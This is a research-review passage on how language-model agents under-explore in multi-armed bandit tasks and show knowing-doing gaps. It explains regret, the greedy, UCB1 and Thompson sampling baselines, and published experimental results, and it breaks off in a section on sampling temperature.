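# Exploration failures and knowing-doing gaps in language-model sequential decisions

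## What does it mean to explore, and how is failure measured?

Exploration failures and knowing-doing gaps are two faults that researchers have found in large language models when they make a series of decisions instead of answering a single question. A model with an exploration failure typically settles early on an option that looks good and never tries better ones, or tries them too few times to learn that they are better. A model with a knowing-doing gap works out the right action and then takes a different one. Both faults matter for language-model agents, which act step by step towards a goal someone has set, because they often have to learn how their surroundings work while their results already count.

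Much of the evidence comes from the multi-armed bandit, a mathematical problem studied since the 1930s. It is far simpler than most tasks people want agents for, but theorists already know how well a good explorer can do on it, so researchers can measure how far a model falls short.

### The agent and the bandit problem

A language model only produces text, so an agent needs software, called a harness, to turn that text into actions. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) used a typical setup in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*. At each step, the harness gives the model instructions for the task and the answer format, along with a record of recent steps and their rewards. The model writes out its reasoning, called a chain of thought, and then a line that names its action. The harness looks for that line, carries out the action, adds the result to the record and calls the model again. If it finds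 no valid action, it carries out a random one.

In one task, the prompt describes a room with five coloured buttons and gives the model the goal of maximising its total reward. The record might show that green gave a reward of 0.3 and blue gave 0.1. The model's parameters stay fixed during the run, so it can learn about the buttons only from the record.

The buttons are a bandit problem. In the basic version, described in the textbook *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019), an algorithm picks one of K actions, called arms, in each of T rounds. It then receives a reward drawn at random from that arm's distribution, which never changes. The algorithm doesn't know the distributions, and it doesn't see what rewards the other arms would have given. The name comes from a gambler in front of several slot machines ("one-armed bandits") that look identical but pay differently. Medical trials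 were an early motivation, since a doctor with several treatments learns about each one only by giving it to a patient, who might have done better on another. In the simplest case, every reward is 0 or 1, and an arm's distribution is fully described by its mean, the probability that the reward is 1.

Exploitation, which means taking the option that looks best so far, conflicts with exploration, which means trying options to learn about them. Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024) ran some of the first bandit experiments on language models. In *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*, they describe exploration as making decisions that may be worse in the short term in order to gain information. They chose bandits because the problem separates exploration from generalising from examples and planning ahead, which a decision-maker also needs to do.

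### Regret, and why greedy choice fails

The standard yardstick is regret: the reward lost by not choosing the best action, added up over the steps taken. If μ* is the mean of the best arm and μ(a_t) is the mean of the arm chosen in round t, then

$$R(T) = \mu^* \cdot T - \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mu(a_t).$$

The formula uses the arms' true means rather than the rewards the agent received, so a lucky payout from a bad arm doesn't reduce regret. Theorists care most about how regret grows. An agent stuck on a bad arm loses the same amount every round, so its regret grows linearly, while an agent that is learning loses less and less per round. Lai and Robbins proved in 1985 that, under mild assumptions, even the best algorithms' regret grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of rounds, which is a very slow rate.

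The obvious strategy is greedy. The agent tries each arm once, then always chooses the arm with the highest average reward so far. Suppose the good arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.6, the bad arm does so with probability 0.4, and both otherwise give 0. The probability that the good arm gives 0 on its first pull and the bad arm gives 1 is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. When this happens, the agent keeps pulling the bad arm. The bad arm's average drifts down towards 0.4, but the early success means it never reaches 0. The good arm's average stays at 0 because the agent never pulls that arm again.

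Ties raise the chance of permanent failure. Both arms show 0 with probability 0.24. If the agent breaks ties at random, the first arm to give a reward then keeps the lead permanently, and with probability 0.4 that is the bad arm. The chance of permanent failure is therefore at least 0.16 + 0.096, or about a quarter. Each such run loses 0.2 per round indefinitely, so expected regret is at least 0.05 per round.

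Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025), in *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, cite the classic example of greedy failure, in which the best arm returns 0 on its first sample. Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2023), in *Bandit Social Learning*, gave the first general results on how the greedy algorithm fails. *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (2026) summarizes results showing that such failures still have a substantial probability when the algorithm starts with many samples rather than one per arm, and that they also occur when the chooser is modestly optimistic or pessimistic about uncertain arms.

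Greedy choice sometimes works. For problems with a finite set of possible reward patterns, Slivkins and colleagues show that greedy succeeds exactly when learning the true mean of any inferior arm would be enough, given what the agent knows in advance, to show that the arm is inferior. This holds, for example, when the means of two arms sum to a known value. If the sum is 1 and one arm has a mean of 0.4, the other must have a mean of 0.6. In an ordinary bandit, an arm with a mean of 0.4 might be the best, and greedy can stay on it indefinitely. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Algorithms in Multi-Armed Bandit with Many Arms* (2020) shows that with very many arms, greedy explores as a side effect and its regret grows more slowly than linearly, though not at the optimal rate. A language model that behaves greedily is therefore making a mistake in most bandits, including the small ones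 researchers usually test, but not in every task.

### Algorithms that explore

The simplest repair is epsilon-greedy, which picks an arm at random with a small probability ε and otherwise picks the arm with the best average. It can't get stuck forever, but if ε is constant, it never stops exploring. In the two-armed example with ε = 0.1, half of the random pulls land on the bad arm, which adds 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.01 to regret per round even after the agent has plenty of evidence. Regret therefore still grows linearly, though much more slowly. Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002) proved in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem* that regret becomes logarithmic if ε shrinks in proportion to one over the number of rounds. However, setting the rate requires knowing roughly how far apart the two best arms are, and in their simulations performance degraded quickly when the algorithm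 was badly tuned.

The same paper introduced UCB1, the best-known of the upper-confidence-bound (UCB) algorithms. After trying each arm once, UCB1 gives every arm a score and picks the highest:

$$\text{score} = \text{average reward} + \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln t}{n}}$$

Here t is the number of pulls so far and n is the number of pulls of that arm. The square root is a bonus for uncertainty. It shrinks as the arm gets more trials and grows slowly while the algorithm pulls other arms, so the algorithm never abandons an arm permanently. The textbook calls this optimism under uncertainty, which means treating each arm as if it were as good as the observations still allow. The algorithm may therefore choose an arm because its average is high or because it has had few trials.

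Suppose an agent has made ten pulls of three arms.

| Arm | Successes / pulls | Average | Bonus | UCB1 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 / 5 | 0.60 | 0.96 | 1.56 |
| B | 2 / 4 | 0.50 | 1.07 | 1.57 |
| C | 0 / 1 | 0.00 | 2.15 | 2.15 |

A greedy agent chooses A. UCB1 chooses C, the arm with the worst record, because a single failure is very little evidence of how good it is. If C fails again, its score drops to about 1.55, while A and B rise slightly to 1.58 and 1.59, so UCB1 chooses B next.

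Thompson sampling explores through random draws rather than a bonus. It keeps a probability distribution over each arm's mean and updates that distribution after every reward. To choose an arm, it draws one value from each distribution and picks the arm with the highest draw. *A Component-Based Survey of Interactions Between Large Language Models and Multi-Armed Bandits* (Chen, Lv and Xie, 2026) lists it as posterior sampling, where "posterior" means a belief updated on the evidence. If every mean between 0 and 1 was equally likely at the start, arm C still has a one-in-four chance of a mean above 0.5 after one failure. Thompson sampling will therefore try it again occasionally, and less often if it keeps failing.

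UCB1 and Thompson sampling are the usual baselines for language models. The monograph *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) also treats UCB's optimism as a design principle for much richer problems, which is partly why researchers take a model's behaviour on bandits seriously.

### What information is worth

None of these algorithms calculates whether a particular experiment is worth the reward it gives up. In small problems, one can calculate this directly. For example, a known arm might always give a reward of 0.5, while an unknown arm either always gives 1, with probability 0.4, or always gives 0. The unknown arm's expected reward is 0.4, so an agent that considers only the next round will never try it.

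Now suppose the agent tries the unknown arm first and then keeps whichever arm proves better. The first round yields 0.4 on average. Each later round yields 1 with probability 0.4 and 0.5 with probability 0.6, for an average of 0.7. The expected total over T rounds is therefore 0.4 + 0.7(T − 1), compared with 0.5T for staying with the known arm. Trying the unknown arm is worse over one round (0.4 versus 0.5), but better over two (1.1 versus 1.0) and over ten (6.7 versus 5).

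The value of information is the expected gain in later reward from what the agent learns from an action. In this example it is 0.2 for each remaining round, or 0.2(T − 1) in total, and the agent gives up 0.1 in the first round to get it. Information has value only if there are later rounds in which to use it and it could change a choice. If the unknown arm's reward could be at most 0.45, the agent would still learn something by trying it, but the information would have no value because it could not change the agent's choice.

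UCB1's bonus is a rough approximation of this quantity but, unlike it, doesn't fall to zero as the last round approaches. So UCB1 can explore more than is sensible in a short run. This matters when interpreting language-model experiments, many of which last only 50 or 100 rounds.

### Measuring failure in short runs

Regret guarantees describe long-run performance. In the two-armed example, the bound that Auer and colleagues proved for UCB1 exceeds the greatest possible regret until about round 1,500. Runs that long are expensive with a language model, because every round needs a new call and experimenters must repeat each run many times to average out luck. Researchers have therefore added measures based on the pattern of choices.

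Action coverage is the share of available actions tried at least once. Schmied and colleagues use it to detect models that stop trying new actions. If coverage levels off at 40% after ten steps, for example, the other 60% of actions go untried. Low coverage is strong evidence of a failure when there are enough rounds to try everything, but high coverage proves little about whether the agent explored enough. The unlucky greedy agent above tried both of its arms, so its coverage was 100%, but it never identified the better one.

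Krishnamurthy and colleagues defined two further measures. A run has a suffix failure from round t if the agent never chooses the best arm between round t and the end. They usually set t at the halfway point and report the share of runs that fail. More rounds are unlikely to fix this, because the agent gathers no new evidence about the arm it has dropped. In a uniform-like failure, the agent keeps spreading its choices over all the arms and never acts on what it has learned. To detect this, they multiply the share of rounds that went to the least-chosen arm by the number of arms, which gives 1 if the choices are perfectly even and 0 if some arm was never chosen. They set no fixed threshold, but look for a value that doesn't fall over time and stays well above the values for UCB and Thompson sampling.

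The following figures come from their main test, which lasts 100 rounds and has five arms, one with a mean reward of 0.6 and four with a mean of 0.4. Reward is rescaled so that 0 is the expected result of always playing a bad arm and 1 is the expected result of always playing the best. GPT-4 here means the June 2023 version of OpenAI's model, run with the plainest prompt they used.

| Agent | Runs | Median reward | Suffix failures, second half | Evenness of choices | Rounds with a greedy choice |
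|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 1,000 | 0.40 | 48% | 0.05 | 100% |
| UCB | 1,000 | 0.55 | 2% | 0.18 | 76% |
| Thompson sampling | 1,000 | 0.47 | 1% | 0.28 | 62% |
| GPT-4, basic prompt | 10 | 0.63 | 50% | 0.03 | 52% |

GPT-4 ranks first by reward, but in half of its runs it never chose the best arm in the last 50 rounds, about the same rate as the greedy algorithm.

Reward can hide this because some runs find the best arm early by luck and stay with it. These runs collect nearly the maximum, while UCB and Thompson sampling are still giving up reward to explore and have had little time to benefit from it. Reward is also very noisy in runs this short. The randomness of the payouts alone gives a single run a standard deviation of about 0.25 on this scale, so GPT-4's lead of 0.08 over UCB, from ten runs, is almost no evidence that it does better. When Krishnamurthy and colleagues extended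 the test to 500 rounds with the same prompt, more than 60% of the runs had suffix failures and the model's reward fell well below that of both baselines.

Regret removes the noise in the payouts, but a short run can still distort it. Schmied and colleagues found that two sizes of Google's Gemma2 model had lower regret than UCB after 50 steps with 20 arms. They attribute this to the short run, and the arithmetic supports that explanation, since UCB uses 20 of its 50 steps to try each arm once. They also describe UCB as the upper limit on an agent's performance, which can't be quite right for runs this short.

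The last column of the table shows that UCB chooses the arm with the best average in about three rounds out of four, so frequent greedy choices are not by themselves a sign of failure. UCB differs from the greedy algorithm in the remaining quarter of rounds, when it chooses other arms.

### The knowing-doing gap

A model shows a knowing-doing gap when it states or encodes the information that identifies the right action but takes a different action. In the three-armed example above, a model told to follow UCB1 would show the gap if it correctly computed the scores 1.56, 1.57 and 2.15 but then pulled A.

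Pfeffer and Sutton's management book *The knowing-doing gap* (2000) used the phrase "knowing-doing gap" for the distance between what firms know they should do and what they do. In late 2024 the phrase appeared in two game benchmarks for language models. In *BALROG* (Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues, 2024), models played NetHack, a notoriously hard dungeon game. They often died from eating rotten food or left the dungeon soon after the start, which ends the game at once. When asked about these actions in a separate conversation, they correctly identified both as deadly. *LMAct* (Ruoss, Pardo and colleagues, 2024) used the phrase for models that had expert knowledge of chess but could barely play it, and linked it to the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's notion of "know-how", which is distinct from knowing facts.

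Schmied and colleagues took the term from these benchmarks and applied it to a bandit test. They instructed a model to compute the UCB scores in its chain of thought and act on them, then recorded how often the scores pointed to the correct arm and how often the model chose it. *PaperGuide* (2026) reused the test with three arms and 50 steps per run. The benchmarks and the bandit test don't measure quite the same thing. A model that can describe the dangers of rotten food in a separate conversation may not have used that knowledge during play, when its prompt was full of other things. In the bandit test, the correct answer is already written a few lines above the action, so a failure to choose it is much better evidence of a break between reasoning and acting. The bandit test is also narrower, because it shows that the model failed to follow UCB as instructed, and in a run of 50 steps the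 UCB choice isn't always the one that would have earned the most.

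## Do language models explore too little in bandit problems?

Language models explore too little in most published tests, though how badly depends on the model, the difficulty of the problem and the prompt. Krishnamurthy and colleagues found GPT-4's 50% rate of suffix failures using their plainest prompt. That result might have been an accident of the prompt's wording, so they put much of their effort into varying the prompt.

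### Thirty-two prompts and three models

Besides GPT-4, they tested GPT-3.5 and Meta's Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters. Their hard problem is the five-armed one already described, with a gap of 0.2 between the best arm and the rest. Their easy problem has four arms and a gap of 0.5. Both last 100 rounds.

Five either-or choices gave 32 prompts:

- The model presses coloured buttons in a room, or it picks advertisements to show to website visitors. Recommendation systems often use bandit algorithms, so advertisements might bring those algorithms to mind.
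- The prompt is neutral, or it hints at the need to balance exploration and exploitation.
- The record lists every past round, or it gives only the number of pulls and the average reward for each arm. A summary spares the model the arithmetic.
- The model names one arm, or it gives a probability for each arm and the harness draws one at random.
- The model answers at once, or it first writes a chain of thought.

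They also varied the temperature, which controls how random the model's output is. At temperature 0 the output is deterministic, so any exploration has to come from the model itself rather than from random sampling.

GPT-3.5 played 20 runs in each of 48 combinations of prompt and temperature. GPT-4 cost about ten times as much, so it played ten runs in each of ten combinations. The runs took about 250,000 model calls in total.

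Krishnamurthy and colleagues plotted each combination as a dot. The horizontal axis shows the share of runs with a suffix failure in the second half, and the vertical axis shows how evenly the model spread its choices. UCB and Thompson sampling sit near the left edge and fairly low, because they rarely stop choosing the best arm and come to favour the better ones. The greedy algorithm is at the bottom, far to the right. An agent that picks at random would be high on the left. Epsilon-greedy traces a curve between the greedy and random positions as ε changes.

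Only five of the dots have a suffix failure rate below 15%. Four of those five show uniform-like failures instead, with evenness between 0.41 and 0.66. That leaves one success, a GPT-4 prompt. These are some of the GPT-4 results on the hard problem:

| Change to the basic prompt | Runs with a suffix failure, of 10 | Evenness | Median reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 0.03 | 0.63 |
| Temperature 1 | 4 | 0.04 | 0.70 |
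| Hint to explore | 7 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| Summarised record | 6 | 0.07 | 0.60 |
| Chain of thought | 5 | 0.09 | 0.35 |
| Probabilities instead of one arm | 0 | 0.41 | 0.33 |
| Hint, summary and chain of thought | 3 | 0.09 | 0.68 |
| The same three, plus a reminder to reason | 0 | 0.33 | 0.47 |

Ten runs per row are too few to rank the changes, since the difference between four failures and seven could easily be luck, but they are enough to show that GPT-4 was failing. Six of the eight rows have at least three failures. At UCB's failure rate of 2%, a given row would have that many less than once in a thousand tries.

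Results were much better on the easy problem, where none of the GPT-4 prompts with buttons led to a suffix failure, although each had only three runs. GPT-4 mostly chose greedily, which usually works when the gap between the arms is wide. This probably explains why *SmartPlay* (Wu et al., 2024) found that GPT-4 did well on a two-armed bandit with a gap of 0.6. Such a problem can't distinguish an agent that explores well from a greedy one with ordinary luck.

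### The prompt that worked

The successful prompt, run at temperature 0, combined the hint, the summary and chain-of-thought reasoning. The request to reason appeared at both the start and the end of the message, because GPT-4 often ignored it when it came only at the start. With this prompt, GPT-4 behaved much like Thompson sampling, earning the same median reward and spreading its choices only slightly more evenly across the options.

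The same prompt design didn't work for the other models. With the hint, the summary and the chain of thought, GPT-3.5 chose greedily in every round and had suffix failures in 17 of 20 runs. Llama 2 had them in all ten of its runs. A summary lists each arm's average next to its name, which makes the greedy choice easy to find, and a weaker model may pick it without exploring.

To test whether GPT-4 needed the summary, Krishnamurthy and colleagues reran the successful prompt with the summary and with the full list of past rounds instead, using 40 runs of 200 rounds for each version. Suffix failures rose from about one run in 40 with the summary to about five without it. They take this as evidence that the summary is essential, but the evidence is weaker than that, since a difference this large would arise by chance about one time in five. The version without the summary also had the higher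 median reward (0.65 versus 0.54), and even the greedy algorithm reached 0.60. With the summary, GPT-4 rarely stopped choosing the best arm, which should increase reward in longer runs but had not done so after 200 rounds.

Other evidence does support the idea that processing the record matters. In *Do LLM Agents Have Regret?*, Park and colleagues (2024) ran GPT-4 and the later GPT-4o on the same hard problem, and both succeeded. They prompted the models for reasoning and probabilities, and gave them the record in importance-weighted form, where a result counts for more the less likely the model was to choose that arm. Without the weighting, GPT-4 spread its choices too evenly and GPT-4o had suffix failures.

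Krishnamurthy and colleagues offer two readings of their one success. GPT-4 may already have been able to explore and only needed the right prompt, or the experimenters may have done part of the job for it by summarising its past results. Such a summary is simple in a five-armed bandit, where ten numbers cover everything that matters. In a task where the circumstances change every round, an agent may try an option only once or twice in any given circumstance, so there is little to average. Somebody then has to work out which past cases are relevant, which is a large part of the problem the agent was supposed to solve. Krishnamurthy and colleagues concluded that models may need extra training before they can explore in complex settings.

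Their experiments do not establish the cause. In a smaller test, they gave GPT-3.5 histories of 30 rounds and asked only for the next choice. Two of the prompts that failed over full runs produced single choices within the range of UCB and Thompson sampling. A model can therefore make choices that look reasonable one at a time and still stop choosing the best arm during a full run.

### Exploiting without having to explore

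A model that ends up on a bad arm may have explored too little, or it may have misread the results it had. In *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?*, Harris and Slivkins (2025) separately tested how well models explore and how well they use the results they already have. The August 2026 version covers models up to OpenAI's GPT-5.2.

In a test of exploitation alone, the model received a finished record with the same number of results for each of five arms and had to name the arm with the highest average. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 made more mistakes as the record grew longer and as the top averages moved closer together. GPT-5-mini made none. Some of the 2024 failures therefore probably came from misreading a long list of results, a problem newer models have largely overcome. But the greedy algorithm would also get a perfect score, so this test can't show whether a model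 would explore.

Harder versions used contextual bandits, in which the agent sees some information before each choice and the best arm depends on it. The prompt described the arms as buttons whose rewards were affected by numbers on a screen. Each arm's expected reward was a linear function of those numbers, with random noise added, and the record listed every arm's reward in every past round. The model then saw new numbers and had to pick the best arm.

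Harris and Slivkins compared the models with linear regression, which fits a linear formula to each arm's past rewards and picks the arm with the highest prediction. With two arms and two numbers, GPT-5 models did better than GPT-4 models of similar size, but none beat regression. This comparison favours regression because the rewards were linear, so Harris and Slivkins also built a task in words, with rewards that followed no linear formula. In this task, the model might find an animal or some food in a room and choose whether to eat it or leave. Regression dropped to 70% correct answers, but GPT-5.2 and GPT-4o did worse in every configuration. Harris and Slivkins suggest this is because the rewards were still numbers, so the model had to choose a method of calculation and carry it out correctly.

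They tried two kinds of help, mostly on the older models. One was to shorten the record by keeping only the past cases most similar to the present one, grouping similar cases and reporting their averages, or doing both. This let GPT-4 handle a record of 4,000 rounds, far more than fits in its prompt, and pick the right one of two arms 80–90% of the time. GPT-4o did far worse with five arms and five numbers. It was close to guessing when given group averages, right about 50% of the time when given similar cases, and right about 60% of the time when given both, which was still well below regression.

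The other kind of help was a code interpreter, which lets a model write and run short programs. On the small linear task, GPT-4 with an interpreter did better than GPT-5.2 without one, but the experiment cost about $70 and took over six hours, up from a few dollars and under five minutes. On the task in words, GPT-4o with an interpreter did worse than with any other aid. A reasoning model that writes its own regression might well match the baseline, but Harris and Slivkins could not test this because they could not give the GPT-5 models an interpreter.

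### Proposing what to try

Standard bandit algorithms need few enough arms to try each one. With thousands of possible films or an unlimited number of possible sentences, UCB would spend the whole run trying arms for the first time. Harris and Slivkins shortened the list by asking the model once for a handful of candidates. They then ran UCB1 on those candidates for 1,000 rounds and measured the reward.

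The film task had 943 bandits, each defined by one person's ratings, with 1,682 films as arms. Ten films proposed by Mistral-7B, a small open model, earned about 735 out of 1,000, compared with 570 for ten random films. Sets of 19 films proposed by Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5, another small open model, each earned about 675, compared with 617 for one random film from each of 19 genres.

Another task was to guess the title of a scientific paper from its abstract, scored by how close the answer was in meaning to the real title. Five suggestions from GPT-4o scored between 0.68 and 0.83 in the six fields of physics that Harris and Slivkins report in most detail. Five existing titles that a search method picked for relevance and variety scored between 0.39 and 0.52. All the papers appeared after the model's training data ended, so it can't have memorised the titles.

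This works because the options have meaning. A model trained on text about thousands of films can rule out most of them before any trials, while UCB has no such knowledge. Krishnamurthy and colleagues tested a different ability. In the title task, GPT-4o's best guess alone earned between 0.63 and 0.81, and four more suggestions added at most 0.10. Most of the benefit came from good guessing, and UCB1 did all the learning from results. The two papers are compatible because a model can be good at thinking of options worth trying but bad at deciding how long to keep trying them.

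### When the names of the options mislead

Knowing what options mean can also stop a model from testing them. In *Semantic Bandits*, Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026) gave models three arms that paid 75, 50 and 25, and varied only the arms' names. They built on the prompt that had worked for GPT-4 and kept its summary of average rewards. The names were random strings, correct labels ("Highest", "Intermediate" and "Lowest"), or the same labels with "Highest" and "Lowest" swapped. The figures below show regret as a share of the maximum possible, across three scenarios with fixed rewards.

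| Agent | Random strings | Correct labels | Swapped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.15–0.16 | 0.00–0.03 | 0.71–0.90 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 0.29–0.47 | 0.00–0.04 | 0.79–1.00 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.15 | 0.13–0.15 | 0.17–0.27 |
| UCB1 (ignores names) | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Starting with an arm called "Highest" is reasonable, but staying with it is a mistake, because one pull of each arm would have shown which was best. In one scenario OLMo scored 1.00, meaning it chose the worst arm in every round. Google's Gemini model mostly checked the alternatives, but it still scored 0.56 in a clothing recommendation task where the misleading names drew on everyday knowledge about clothes.

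Qwen and OLMo were also much more likely to try another arm after a reward slightly below zero than after one slightly above it. Subtracting the same amount from every reward doesn't change which arm is best, so this sensitivity to sign is a fault.

Austin and colleagues ran each condition only ten times and say that they can't draw firm statistical conclusions, but chance probably doesn't explain the largest effects. The good results with random strings need more caution, because without noise an agent only has to try each arm once. In the 2024 experiments, the difficulty was to keep sampling arms whose early results had been unlucky.

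### Larger samples and newer models

Two studies by one group at Dublin City University address the problem of small samples. In *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026) gave GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 and DeepSeek a choice of two planets, with 200 runs of 100 rounds in every condition. When both planets gave a reward 25% of the time, at least 90% of the runs at temperature 0 chose one planet in 80 or more of the 100 rounds. This did not lower the expected reward, since the planets were equal, but the models had no information showing that they were equal and seldom tried the other planet.

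When one planet gave a reward 75% of the time and the other 25%, the models at temperature 0 chose the better one in at least 95% of rounds. But the better planet was always X, and the models nearly always started with X, so the test can't show what they would have done after starting on the worse planet. Raising the temperature to as high as 2 evidently didn't make the models explore deliberately. It changed little, except that Gemini began to switch often and sometimes gave invalid answers.

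The group's other study, *Comparative reversal learning reveals rigid adaptation in LLMs under non-stationary uncertainty* (Wang, Ward and Zhang, 2026), tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2 in 200 runs of 250 rounds per condition. The better planet changed from time to time, and the prompt included a warning about this. After a loss, GPT-5.2 and Gemini switched planets 21–24% of the time and DeepSeek about 4%, compared with 50% for people in a reference experiment. After the better planet changed, GPT-5.2 and Gemini stayed with the old one for 7 to 11 rounds on average, while people stayed for about three.

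Staying with the same planet after one loss is often right, because the better planet still lost 20% of the time. Under one of the two schedules of changes, Gemini won 136 rounds and GPT-5.2 won 131, close to the human figure of 137. DeepSeek failed most clearly, with 84 to 118 wins. Wang and colleagues also changed the planets' names and their order in the prompt and found similar learning, so these results don't seem to depend on the names or order used.

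Both studies allowed only single-character answers, with no written reasoning, so they are good evidence about a model's immediate choices but not about what an agent does when it can think first.

Choi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?*, put the problem in a more natural setting. A model had to hand arithmetic questions to one of two other agents, one of which answered correctly 60% of the time and the other 50%. The model saw each agent's past performance and how often it had used that agent, the kind of summary that had helped GPT-4. In 30 runs of 50 rounds, GPT-5, GPT-4 and the small Qwen2.5-7B all tended to settle on one agent within a few rounds, often the worse one. UCB mostly ended up favouring the better agent.

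Fifty rounds are too few to reliably distinguish an agent that is right 60% of the time from one that is right 50% of the time. Even after 25 questions each, the worse agent would have the better record about one time in five, and choosing it in every round would give only five fewer correct answers on average. A model can therefore be excused for sometimes settling on the worse agent, but not for doing so after a few questions and never checking again, as GPT-5 did despite having a summary of the record.

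GPT-5-mini read bandit records perfectly in one test, and GPT-5 committed early in another. Together, these results suggest that language models have improved faster at exploiting than at exploring. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) found a similar imbalance within one task, where longer reasoning reduced losses from misusing evidence by 10.9 percentage points and losses from gathering the wrong evidence by only 3.0. None of these studies tested the strongest models available in late 2026, so how far the imbalance persists in them is unknown.

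## Why do models settle on an option too early?

A model could stop exploring because it follows the best reward so far, repeats whichever action appears most often in its record, takes too little account of how uncertain its estimates are, or trusts the names of the options over their results. Ordinary play rarely separates these causes. A model that has pressed the green button thirty times has usually done so because green gave good rewards. Green is then both the best-looking and the most frequent option, so any of these causes would lead the model to press it again. To separate the causes, researchers have built records that a model would be unlikely to produce itself, or changed details that shouldn't affect the choice.

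Models might learn each habit from the text they were trained to imitate, the prompt might bring it out, or the model might do too little computation before each choice. There is much less evidence for these causes than for the habits themselves.

### Following the best reward so far

Schmied and colleagues measured greediness in Gemma2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. Each model played 64 bandits for 50 steps each at temperature 0, with coloured buttons as the arms. With ten arms and a chain of thought, the smallest model tried 40% of the arms and the two larger models tried 65%. Without a chain of thought, all three tried only about 25%. With 20 arms, the largest models tried 45%.

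Coverage stopped rising after about ten steps. It stayed flat when Schmied and colleagues extended the ten-arm runs to 100 steps for the smallest and largest models, so those models weren't just exploring slowly. Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models also levelled off, and their best coverage with 20 arms was 65% and 35% respectively. Schmied and colleagues attribute the plateau to the models putting too much probability on an arm once it has given a good reward, which leaves little for untried arms.

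Leaving some arms untried isn't always a mistake. The arms' true means came from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. With 40 steps left, an agent that knew this and saw rewards without noise should stop exploring if it has found an arm worth more than about 1.4. The best of six or seven arms exceeds that value about 40% of the time, so 65% coverage is weaker evidence of too little exploration than it seems.

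When the harness made the models try every arm once at the start, regret fell for all three sizes, which is better evidence that settling early was a mistake. The models could evidently use the results once they had them, and within 50 steps the extra trials had saved more regret than they added.

Reward can't be the whole explanation either, because some of what looks like greediness depends on the prompt. When Schmied and colleagues labelled the arms with numbers instead of colours, the 27B model's coverage rose to almost 90% with 10 arms and 60% with 20. Numbers have an obvious order, which may make it easier to work out which arm to try next, but nobody has tested this.

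### Copying the record

To separate the effect of reward from that of repetition, Schmied and colleagues wrote the action histories themselves. Each history began with two to ten random pulls in a ten-armed bandit. They then repeated the last action up to 100 times and calculated the probability that the model would choose each arm next. They counted a choice of the most frequent arm as greedy if that arm was also the best-rewarded one, and as frequency bias only if another arm in the history had a better reward.

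The 2B model chose the most frequent action in 96% of cases, and it became more certain of that action with more repetitions. The 27B model did so in only 14% of cases and became less certain with more repetitions. It mostly chose the arm with the best reward instead, which still wasn't good exploration. Ten random pulls reach only six or seven of ten arms on average, so there was nearly always an untried arm.

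Schmied and colleagues suggest that the copying may come from training on text or from the limited abilities of small models. Training to predict text can teach a model to continue a pattern it has just seen many times. Small networks trained to imitate demonstrations have a similar fault, which researchers call copycat bias.

This suggests why larger models lose the bias toward copying but keep the other one. The evidence against copying is in the record, next to each action, and larger models are better at reading it. But the record contains no reward for an arm that nobody has tried. To choose that arm, the model has to estimate the value of a result it hasn't seen, and predicting text may give it little practice at that.

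The two biases have been measured, but this account of their origin is conjecture. All the Gemma2 models had also been trained to follow instructions, which might have contributed. Testing models from before and after that training on the same histories would help show whether it did. Reinforcement fine-tuning later reduced the 2B model's copying but did not eliminate it.

### Slow learning or simple repetition?

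A model might read its rewards correctly and still give too little weight to how few observations lie behind them. Wang and colleagues looked for a general account of rigid choice in their experiment with two planets and fixed reward rates. They fitted a standard learning model from psychology to the language models' choices. In this model, each planet has an estimated value V, which starts at 0. After a visit with reward r, the value of that planet changes to

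$$V + A(r - V),$$

where A is the learning rate. The probability of choosing planet Y over planet X is then

$$P(Y) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-b(V_Y - V_X)}}.$$

The number b measures how strictly the agent's choices follow its estimated values. At b = 0 the agent is equally likely to pick either planet, and when b is large it nearly always picks the one with the higher estimated value.

When both planets gave a reward 25% of the time, the fitted learning rates were between 0.09 and 0.22. When one planet was better, they were between 0.17 and 0.33. The fitted b was almost exactly 5, the highest value the procedure allowed, in every case except Gemini at temperature 2 with unequal planets, where it was 0.93. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models learn slowly and choose almost deterministically, so early luck becomes a fixed preference. For example, with a learning rate of 0.15, a loss lowers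 a planet's value from 0.25 to only about 0.21.

Wang and colleagues attribute the high b to real determinism rather than to the cap, but a b of 5 is too low to produce the behaviour they saw. Suppose a model has settled on one of the two equal planets, with an estimated value of 0.25, while the other planet's value is still 0. With b = 5, the formula gives a 78% chance of staying, so the model should switch in about 22% of rounds. At temperature 0, the real models switched after only 3% to 9% of losses, and almost never after wins.

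Either b should be much higher, or the language models also repeat their past choices regardless of value, which would resemble the frequency bias in Gemma2. The fitted model has no term for repetition, so repetition would look like slow learning. Wang and colleagues list such a term among the extensions that could show whether their model is misspecified. The rigidity is well measured, but the learning rates are only one possible explanation for it.

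The formula also leaves out how many times the agent has visited each planet, so it can't show whether a model responds to uncertainty. *Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives more direct evidence that models make poor use of uncertainty. It used choice models that distinguish random exploration from directed exploration, which means choosing an option because its value is uncertain. It found limited directed exploration in language models, and more of it when the models could reason first. A still cleaner test would keep the average rewards in the record fixed and vary only how many times each option had been chosen.

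### Why a higher temperature doesn't fix it

If a model's choices are too predictable, making its output more random looks like an obvious remedy. A language model gives every possible next token (a word or part of a word) a score z, and the temperature τ controls how the scores become probabilities:

$$P(v) = \frac{e^{z_v/\tau}}{\sum_u e^{z_u/\tau}}.$$

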